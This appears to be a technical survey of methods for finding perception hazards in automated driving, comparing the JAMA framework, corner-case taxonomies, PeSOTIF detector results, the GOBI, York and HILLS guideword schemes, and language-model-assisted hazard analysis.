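The Japanese car industry has developed a more systematic version of the optical approach. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) cites an estimate that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate its safety with 95% confidence. The test would have to start again after any change to the system. Another option is to collect and classify scenarios from recorded traffic, but this misses whatever nobody has recorded. The association therefore derives its scenarios from physical principles.

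The case for doing so is that scenes are endless, but a sensor depends on only a few physical processes, each of which can go wrong in a limited number of ways. Fog is a good example. To a close approximation, the share of an object's contrast that survives is

remaining contrast = exp(−*βx*)

where *x* is the distance in metres and *β* describes the density of the fog. With *β* = 0.02, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The formula applies to any street and any object. A tester can vary two numbers to find where the system begins to fail, instead of collecting thousands of foggy scenes.

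The 2026 framework models eleven such disturbances in detail, five for radar, three for LiDAR and three for cameras. The camera models cover occlusion, loss of fine detail and contrast, and saturation from too much light. For these hazards, the approach is better than a list of examples because it gives engineers a reason to believe they have covered the main ways of losing a signal.

The three camera models do not describe what a network has learned. The fog formula gives the same result for a person in a coat and a person in a bear costume, but a network may recognise only the first. Physics limits the ways light can fail to reach a sensor but not the misleading cues in training images, so the argument from finite principles does not extend to texture or background shortcuts.

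The approach extends to some calculations inside a network, such as the subsampling behind one-pixel errors. Engineers could write a principle model for subsampling much as they do for a lens.

The framework also limits its evaluation to accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Preventable but unforeseeable events fall outside it, though developers should still collect them and use them to improve the system. A collision with a person in a bear costume is preventable, because a careful driver would avoid it. Whether it is foreseeable depends partly on whether anyone has thought of it, and it would be hard to claim that nobody had if it appeared in a published list.

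ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) reflects the Japanese approach but applies only to limited-access highways. Pedestrians and odd objects are rarer there than in cities, so a method centred on sensors and traffic misses less. The Japanese framework has since moved on to general roads, and its 2026 edition added scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, who vary much more in appearance than cars do.

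### Sorting cases by what is unusual

Other researchers sort difficult situations by what is unusual about them. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) uses five levels, ordered by how hard it should be in theory to detect that something is wrong. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each level, with the nearest entry in the optical checklist.

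| Level | What is unusual | Example | Nearest checklist entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The values of some or most pixels | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image | Row 125, on light that is too strong |
| Domain | The general surroundings | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where everyone drives on the left | Rows on training data that covers too few variants |
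| Object | A single thing | A bear stands in a residential street | Row 552, on unexpected objects |
| Scene | The place or number of known objects | A storm has blown a tree onto a city street | Row 283, on out-of-place objects |
| Scenario | The course of events | A person steps into the road from behind a parked trailer | Rows on objects that hide one another |

The checklist has something relevant at every level, but Breitenstein and colleagues add concrete examples, with enough detail to guide someone who wants to film each situation. A tester can work out what to bring to the test track from "a person with a rollator and a person on crutches", but not from "unexpected object".

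The scheme can also mislead a team that uses its levels to set priorities, because the levels reflect how hard a case is to detect, not how dangerous it is. Overexposure is at the lowest level but can hide a pedestrian completely. At the highest level, the network may recognise the person behind the trailer as soon as she appears, and the remaining problem is to brake in time.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to radar and LiDAR and grouped its levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists some of the paper's examples, including interference between radar signals, dirt on a camera lens, animals, and people on a billboard. The billboard is a useful test for a camera because a network could recognise the people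 correctly and still be wrong to report pedestrians.

They also added a *method layer* for cases that arise from uncertainty in the method or the data distribution. A photograph that a network gets wrong only after a one-pixel shift belongs in this layer, because nothing in the scene is unusual. Other cases are harder to place. In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) classify a pedestrian in a costume as an object-level case, but they also say that method-layer cases can result from incomplete training data, which is probably why a network would miss that pedestrian.

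SOTIF's terms resolve this overlap because the five levels describe triggering conditions and the method layer describes functional insufficiencies. The costumed pedestrian therefore needs an entry in both.

### PeSOTIF: weather against odd objects

PeSOTIF, a dataset from 2022, applies a similar division to real images. Its 1,126 frames come from accident videos, road tests and existing datasets. The "environment" part covers rain, snow, airborne particles and difficult light, each with natural and man-made ("handcraft") examples. Handcraft causes include a sprinkler, a full-beam headlamp and raindrops added by software. The "object" part contains familiar road users with an odd appearance or posture, such as an overturned car or a person lying on the ground. It also contains uncommon things such as animals and landslides.

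The dataset's makers trained a YOLOv5 detector on ordinary driving images. Its average precision was 65.6 on test images from the same source but 45.9 on PeSOTIF. They then combined five such detectors and tested them on each part of PeSOTIF separately. They measured average recall, which is the share of labelled objects that the detectors found, averaged over the classes.

| Images | Average precision | Average recall |
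|---|---|---|
| All of PeSOTIF | 44.7 | 28.7% |
| Environment | 44.1 | 27.6% |
| Object | 60.3 | 34.8% |
| Natural causes only | 42.2 | 31.8% |
| Handcraft causes only | 63.0 | 31.7% |

The dataset's makers conclude that bad weather and light harm detection more than odd appearances do. Their comparison supports an optical checklist less strongly than it seems to. They labelled only 11 classes, including car, person and traffic cone, and none fits an animal or a landslip, so a detector that misses a deer probably loses no points. The parts of the dataset also differ in their scenes and mix of classes, which may be why recall is lower for the environment part than for either of the two groups that compose it.

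The makers studied one failure that comes from what detectors learn and that no weather category would suggest. Detectors confused street cleaners with traffic cones because the cleaners' uniforms have similar colours and stripes, and this was more likely when a worker stooped or sat on the ground.

Zhou and colleagues later used PeSOTIF to test ten vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 and a newer specialised detector, RT-DETRv4. The best of the ten, Gemini 3, had an average precision of 69.5 without training on the dataset. On the object images, it had higher precision and recall than both specialised detectors, RT-DETRv4 and YOLOv5. YOLOv5's precision on these images was competitive, but it found far fewer of the objects, so its fairly good score in the earlier test did not reflect how many it missed.

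Gemini 3 did best on natural rain, snow and glare, but YOLOv5 had the highest average precision on the handcraft images, so a team that tests only with sprinklers and simulated raindrops could choose the wrong system for real weather.

The result depends partly on rulers that Zhou and colleagues drew along the edges of each picture to help the models state positions. Without the rulers, Gemini 3's score fell to 52.5, and RT-DETRv4 scored higher than every vision-language model. The vision-language models were also too slow for real-time driving, so the group recommends them as a second check on the main detector. Another limitation is that some of PeSOTIF's pictures may have been in the models' training data, because the dataset has been public since 2022.

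### Lists that start from the network

Engineers can also start with the network's weaknesses and then look for the conditions that expose them. In 2020, Willers and colleagues at Bosch listed nine "safety concerns" in the same paper where they argued that failures may lie in pixel data no human category describes. Abrecht and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first list, expanded it to fourteen. A safety concern is the source of a functional insufficiency, so it comes one step before the SOTIF chain. The examples in the table come partly from their paper and partly from the experiments described earlier.

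| Source | Safety concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can fully specify the operating conditions; data covers them incompletely; they change over time | Electric scooters appear after the training data is complete, and the network takes their riders for pedestrians |
| The data | Test data leaks into development; labels are poor; data is biased; data does not match the place of use | A network trained on Cityscapes flags ordinary Indian scenery as anomalous |
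| The network | Design choices have side effects; confidence is unreliable; small changes alter the output; nobody can follow how it reaches an answer | A one-pixel shift changes the label |
| The evaluation | Intention, specification and result differ; average scores ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown | A network misses every wheelchair user, and its average score barely falls |

This list covers much that the optical checklist lacks, such as the selection of test images. Abrecht and colleagues warn about leaks and test sets with too many easy pictures. They also connect safety to training, since the usual loss treats all wrong labels alike even though labelling a person as road is far more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck.

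Starting from the source of a failure also helps engineers choose a remedy. A car may miss a stop sign because the network has never learned that type of sign or because someone has attached a sticker designed to fool it. Training the network on pictures of the unfamiliar sign can help with the first problem but will do little against the sticker.

A tester cannot work out what to photograph from an entry as general as "insufficient coverage", and the checklist's own rows on training data have much the same limitation. Abrecht and colleagues accept this and set out only the problems, because remedies depend on the particular system. They suggest using a catalogue such as Breitenstein's to set goals for data coverage, and the two kinds of list do work better together than alone.

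ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a standard for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses similar concerns. Abrecht and colleagues say that the safety concerns helped to inspire it. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it gives the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning of the standards they reviewed. It covers properties such as robustness, generalisation, predictability and bias, and recommends measures such as redundant systems, robustness tests and altered copies of training images.

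Pavlitska and colleagues examined five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They assessed each one as a possible cause of accidents, rating how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still take control. They also assessed each one as an opening for an attacker, rating the impact of an attack and how easy it would be to carry out.

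An object that appears by chance once in a million kilometres seems a minor risk, but it matters more in the second analysis, because someone who knows that the network cannot recognise it can put it in front of a car on purpose. Pavlitska and colleagues rate this risk as high. They also rate implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, as a greater problem for security than for ordinary safety. They based these ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a panel of other experts, so the analysis is more useful for suggesting questions than for ranking dangers.

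### Difficult only for a particular network

Breitenstein and colleagues include a rush-hour traffic jam among their scene-level examples, the kind of entry that led Schmidt and colleagues to define corner cases by what the training data lacks. They replace the five levels with two types. In a *semantic* case, a new object appears in part of an image that otherwise looks familiar, like a bear in an ordinary street. In a *co-variate* case, the whole image looks unfamiliar although it contains only known classes, like a street in fog for a network trained in clear weather. If *P* is the probability under the training data, *x* the image and *y* its label, the definitions are roughly

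- semantic: *P*(*y*) ≈ 0 and *P*(the new part of *x*) ≈ 0, but *P*(*x*) > 0
- co-variate: *P*(*x*) ≈ 0, but *P*(*y*) > 0

This division is similar to the one between learned and optical causes, but not identical. Once the training data includes enough foggy images, fog is by definition no longer a co-variate case, but thick fog still hides pedestrians. Likewise, the man in the low sun would no longer be a corner case for a network trained on thousands of overexposed frames, but the network would still fail to detect him. Schmidt and colleagues recognise that some situations lack the necessary information and leave them to future work. Their definition therefore works well for unfamiliar inputs, but it needs something like the optical checklist to cover those situations.

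It also needs a measure of similarity, because any exact arrangement of pixels is extremely unlikely. Schmidt and colleagues use a segmentation network for this. They run all the training images through the network's first part and average each resulting feature over the image, which gives one list of numbers per image. One version of the detector scores a new image by its distance from the 50th-nearest training image. Another fits a smooth density to the training images and flags new images where the density is low.

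With a network trained on Cityscapes, the density version had a false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) of 0.8% for Indian streets and 0.3% for a set of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. These rates are low, but the images also came from other places and cameras, so the detector may have responded to those differences as well as to the weather. The FPR95 was 64.1% in a fairer test, which added artificial fog to Cityscapes images.

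The next table compares three densities of artificial fog. Visibility, calculated from the fog formula, is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The last column gives the mean IoU of Prior2Former, the network that detects unknown objects without examples of them.

| Fog density *β* | Visibility | FPR95 of the fog detector | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 84.3% | 75.8 |
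| 0.01 | 300 m | 44.8% | 73.6 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 7.0% | 68.5 |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that the detector misses mainly the fog that does little harm. Their figures fit this explanation, and a detector that ignored harmless fog would be more useful than one that stopped the car for any haze. But the strong correlations they report come from only three fog densities, and three values that move in the same direction almost always produce a high correlation. For semantic cases, they show that the networks can pick out a frisbee and a bear, but they rely on earlier studies for the rest.

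They also added fog to the Lost and Found images to test both types together. Prior2Former found the lost cargo about as well in the thickest fog as in clear air, with an FPR95 of 17.6% compared with 16.8%. A second network, U3HS, did worse, with its FPR95 rising from 26.1% to 40.8%. Prior2Former's result offers only limited reassurance, because an object 20 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast even in the thickest of these fogs. A harder test would place the cargo further away, where a fast car needs to detect it.

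## Guidewords for scene content and for perception outputs

ISO 21448 includes some examples of triggering conditions but, as Czarnecki points out, no systematic method for finding others. Guidewords are one such method, and three recent proposals apply them to more than light and cameras. GOBI applies them to the contents of a road scene, a method from the University of York to a perception system's outputs, and HILLS partly to the way engineers build and train a network.

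### GOBI: hazards on the road

GOBI, which Czarnecki developed at the University of Waterloo in Canada, combines guidewords with an *ontology*, an organised vocabulary of the things that can be present in a setting. It has five steps:

1. Build an ontology of everything on and around a road, from lane markings and tunnels to animals, weather and street festivals.
2. Combine its elements with guidewords such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding", and keep the combinations that make sense.
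3. Analyse the causes, effects and likelihood of each resulting hazard, and decide how a car should respond.
4. Search the internet for videos and photographs of the hazard, and check that they are authentic.
5. Annotate the recordings, and add any new elements or hazards they contain to the lists.

The combination of "exploding" and "manhole" describes a real hazard. The New York City Fire Department sent crews to manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018. Gas from a leaking pipe or from smouldering cable insulation collects underground and ignites. The blast can overturn a car or throw the cover tens of metres into the air, and it may leave an open hole in the road. Smoke sometimes rises from the vents for minutes beforehand. A tester can check whether a system recognises the smoke, keeps its distance and tracks the flying cover. The catalogue lists eleven manhole hazards,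 including a cover that bounces under traffic and a person climbing out of the hole.

By 2026 the catalogue had 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first systematic pass with guidewords. Czarnecki identified the rest while finding and analysing recordings. The guidewords may have been useful mainly for starting the search, since a query for one hazard also brings up footage of others. Czarnecki does not compare GOBI with browsing dashcam videos for the same number of hours.

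The recordings also show hazards occurring together. In a 2020 video from Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts and the truck veers towards oncoming traffic. The annotation lists eleven hazardous conditions within 3.6 seconds, including loss of control, debris and a cloud of dust that obscures the view. The optical checklist would put the dust and the debris in separate rows.

GOBI also makes it easier to search for unusual objects, which was difficult for the "variations" cluster in WildDash. An entry such as "costumed pedestrian on roadway" works as a search term. An image generator can supply a first picture, and a reverse image search can then find similar ones.

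The catalogue lists hazards of the road, not weaknesses of neural networks. An exploding manhole endangers even a car with perfect vision. The woman tying her shoe at the kerb becomes a hazard only if the software mistakes her for a litter bin. Some entries, such as "pedestrian in unusual pose on roadway" and "unusually looking vehicle", cover both kinds of problem. But "unusual" there means unusual to people, so these entries would not cover the side of a trailer, as in the Williston crash. Public videos have the same bias, because people upload what they find striking.

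### York: guidewords for what the system reports

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, apply guidewords where a car's perception software passes its model of the surroundings to its decision software. The decision software cannot check this model against another source, so a correct decision rule can still lead to dangerous driving if the model is wrong. The table shows eight of their ten guidewords, with examples for a pedestrian.

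| Guideword | Deviation in the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | A relevant object is missing | The system does not report the pedestrian |
| More | Several reported objects do not exist | Reflections in a glass front appear as extra pedestrians |
| As well as | One reported object does not exist | A shadow appears as a pedestrian |
| Other than | An object has the wrong class | The system reports a post |
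| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | The pedestrian seems to be walking away from the car |
| Early | Detection comes sooner than necessary | The car brakes for someone still far away |
| Late | Detection comes too late for a safe response | The car has no room left to stop |
| Intermittent | An object or its class comes and goes | The system loses the pedestrian in every third frame |

The other two, "less" and "part of", largely repeat "no". Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and suggest that, with experience, several of the guidewords might be reduced to false positives and false negatives. They added "intermittent" because of real malfunctions, such as the changing labels in the Uber crash. "Late" and "intermittent" seem the most valuable additions, because a test on single images cannot reveal either failure.

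These guidewords apply to an error whatever its cause, so they don't identify the cause. Glare, a costume and a one-pixel shift can all remove a pedestrian from the output, and "no" applies to all three and to causes nobody has discovered yet. The York tables have a column for causes, but analysts must fill it from their own knowledge. A tester who reads "the system does not report the pedestrian" doesn't know what to photograph. Zendel and colleagues avoided this problem by filing each hazard where it first occurs, but their list can never include every cause.

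The York method is therefore more useful for designing a system than for choosing test images. If the software detects a pedestrian only intermittently, the designers can require it to keep tracking the pedestrian for a second after the last detection, whatever caused the gap. The guideword "reverse" can lead to a requirement to reject impossible values, such as a negative distance to the car in front. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

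Molloy and McDermid say that such faults still get into cars on the road, which is a fair answer to anyone who objects that competent designers would think of them anyway. But it doesn't show that a session with these guidewords would have done better. Their worked examples cover functions such as lane centring and cruise control, and show only that the method can be carried out. They were applying it to a small delivery robot in a university building to get some first feedback.

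### HILLS: from the whole system to the layers of a network

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes HILLS, a method that divides a system into three levels and applies HAZOP to each. Its example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and the object detector YOLO to find its dock. The table gives one simplified entry for each level.

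| Level | Part | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | The sensor briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes | Check the labels |
| Inner network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer | Consider whether the layer is necessary |

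The first entry could come from any HAZOP. The development level does add to the method, because it requires analysts to examine data collection and labelling. Examining data collection could lead them to run a test like ImageNetV2, although the published entry for data collection concerns an attacker poisoning the data.

They also propose five new guidewords: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" covers data that an attacker has altered, a cause that analysts might otherwise forget. "Wrong" is less helpful. An analyst must already know the right setting to recognise a "wrong setting", whereas "more" and "less" at least indicate a direction.

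Most entries for the inside of the network are too vague to test. One attributes imprecise feature extraction to too few layers and recommends a deeper network, but doesn't specify how many layers are too few or what to measure. A deeper network may not help, since doubling a network's layers did little to reduce its one-pixel errors.

The pooling entry is more promising, because an analyst who knows how pooling contributes to one-pixel errors could turn it into a test with shifted images. But the entry itself does not mention shifts. Entries like this can be useful reminders for experts reviewing a design, but they do not specify a test.

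Qi and colleagues let analysts skip the inner level once they have found and mitigated all hazards at the other two, but analysts can hardly know when they have found them all. The way HILLS connects the levels is also weak. Analysts take a guideword shared by two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", as a hint that one deviation causes the other. The hint depends on their choice of words, which Qi and colleagues concede is subjective.

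### Using language models to write the entries

All these schemes take many hours of expert work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that this is why software developers rarely carry out hazard analyses. They propose that language models do part of the work while people oversee the critical steps. Czarnecki has already used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to suggest combinations of guidewords and road elements and to draft the analyses. He considers people essential for annotating videos, because vision-language models often misidentify objects and miss important cues.

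*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. In every case the malfunction is that the car drives off or accelerates unintentionally, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. The models had to describe the hazard, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and whether the driver could still take control.

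The models were good at naming the people at risk, often scoring close to the maximum of 1, but none scored more than 0.2 on the chain of events that leads to the hazard. Wu and colleagues found that the models left out critical details of the situation, even when their texts sounded plausible.

The risk ratings were poor too. ISO 26262 combines the three ratings into one risk class, and the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 at predicting this class, averaged so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of risky cases that they wrongly put in the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

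These figures are for a drivetrain fault rather than a perception error, so they don't show how well a model would complete a perception checklist. But they suggest that a team should use language models to propose entries and leave the ranking to experts. The experts would also have to add situational details, since a tester cannot stage "pedestrian not detected" without knowing the lighting, the place and the pedestrian's appearance.

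Asking several models may not make a list of possible losses much more complete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that when models from four companies analysed systems such as automatic emergency braking, their lists of losses largely agreed in substance but differed in length. This agreement is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because models trained on similar texts may omit the same losses.

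### One pedestrian at dusk

A man in a dark coat crosses a street shortly after sunset. The car's headlights are on, and another car is coming the other way. The table shows what each scheme would suggest to a tester.

| Scheme | Relevant entries | A test that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Optical checklist | Headlights that light only a small part of the scene, a light that outshines its surroundings, too short an exposure, motion blur | Film him at the edge of the headlight beam, with and without the oncoming car |
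| GOBI | Headlight glare, a broken streetlight, a pedestrian in an unusual pose or with an unusual object | Film someone carrying a mattress under a broken streetlight |
| York | Missing, mislabelled, late or intermittent detection | Measure each of these errors in every film of the crossing |
| HILLS | Wrong labels, too little data | Count the pedestrians at dusk in the training data and recheck their labels |

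The optical checklist is the most useful of the four here because much of the difficulty comes from the light. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) had already turned many of the checklist's entries into concrete scenes for stereo cameras. Row 141, on a focused beam, became a "headlight situation" in which large parts of the picture are underexposed, a scene a tester could film almost as described.

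GOBI covers such an ordinary scene surprisingly poorly. Its three lighting conditions are sun glare, headlight glare and malfunctioning streetlights, and its 25 pedestrian conditions mostly involve people who are vulnerable, look odd or behave dangerously. Combining the guideword "poorly visible" with "pedestrian" would have produced the man in the dark coat, but the published catalogue does not include him.

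The York guidewords give the tester something to measure. For example, the tester can define "late" precisely once the car's speed is known. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, plus another 7 if the system takes half a second to respond. A system that first reports the man at 15 metres is therefore late, even if it labels him correctly. HILLS is the only one of the four that leads directly to counting training examples. Those counts matter because extra training more than halved one network's losses on dark WildDash images.

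None of the four is likely to reveal a shortcut. Suppose the network has learned to recognise a dim, upright shape as a person only if there are white crossing stripes beneath it. Where the stripes have worn away, it misses a pedestrian, although a driver would see him and nothing about him is unusual. GOBI includes faded lane markings, but as a hazard in their own right. To connect the stripes with the missed pedestrian, an analyst would have to suspect that the network uses stripes to find people. A tester could then check this by filming the same pedestrian in the same light with the stripes covered.

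### Candidate guidewords for what networks learn

A catalogue of visual hazards could include guidewords for such failures. The five in the table are a synthesis of the experiments and schemes described so far, not an established method.

| Candidate guideword | What the analyst looks for | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar class | An object for which the network has no correct label | Put a sofa on the road at several distances |
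| Rare appearance | A member of a known class that looks unlike most training examples | Have a person crouch at the kerb, then stand in the same place |
| Misleading context | Surroundings that suggest a different answer | Film a pedestrian with and without the crossing stripes |
| Conflicting cue | Features of the object itself that suggest different classes | Have a street cleaner in a striped uniform sit beside traffic cones |
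| Near-duplicate inconsistency | Almost identical images with different answers | Shift each test image by one pixel in eight directions |

GOBI already has similar words, including "unfamiliar", "misleading", "conflicting" and "out of context". Here, however, an analyst has to judge what is unfamiliar or rare against the network's training data and list of classes, not by what would surprise a driver.

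The candidate guidewords overlap in places. An electric scooter and its rider could count as an unfamiliar class or as a person with a rare appearance, depending on whether the network has a correct label for them. The sitting street cleaner is both a rare appearance and a conflicting cue. To choose between "misleading context" and "conflicting cue", an analyst can ask whether the misleading evidence lies outside the object's outline or within it, although a person reflected in a shop window would still be hard to place. Such overlaps take extra time but do little harm, since it is better to list a hazard twice than to miss it.

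"Near-duplicate inconsistency" fits less well than the others because, much like "intermittent" in the York scheme, it describes the network's behaviour rather than a scene an analyst could photograph. It would work better as a check that testers run on every image they collect, leaving four guidewords for imagining scenes.

An entry must be specific enough for an analyst to build a test from it. For stereo vision, the Vienna group turned row 383, on objects with an unexpected shape, into a house front with a regular grid of windows. That is a good test for an algorithm that matches patches, but useless for one that has to recognise people. An entry should therefore name an object, a change and a comparison, as in "pedestrian, crouching, compared with the same person standing".

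With entries in this form, "unfamiliar class" and "rare appearance" are easy to stage. "Misleading context" is harder because testers have to guess which surroundings the network relies on. They could search for candidates by removing objects from images, as in the sidewalk experiment. Conflicting cues are the hardest to find on real roads, and artificial examples can be hard even for people to recognise. Testers could use Hu and colleagues' rule as the standard for passing such tests, but they would first have to measure people's limits for altered backgrounds and mixed cues.

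There is still no evidence that any of this finds failures earlier. The optical checklist has passed one test, in which algorithms made more errors in the areas that experts had marked as hazardous. The papers on GOBI, the York guidewords and HILLS contain no comparable experiment. The evidence for the five candidates is even weaker, because they come from failures that researchers had already found, so it is unsurprising that "conflicting cue" would have prompted the experiment with the cat in elephant skin.

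A fair trial would use a network whose weaknesses nobody knows yet. Three teams could each choose 100 test scenes, one using the optical checklist, one using the checklist plus the new guidewords, and one working without any list. All three would have the same amount of time and would fix their choices before anyone ran the network. The team without a list matters because experienced testers may find most of the failures without help. The trial would also need more than 100 scenes per team. If the network failed on 10 of one team's scenes and 20 of another's, the difference would be only about two standard errors, and differences in skill between the teams could easily explain it.

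As an easier check, safety engineers could publish a dated list and, a year later, count how many newly reported failures match an entry that was already specific enough to stage as a test.
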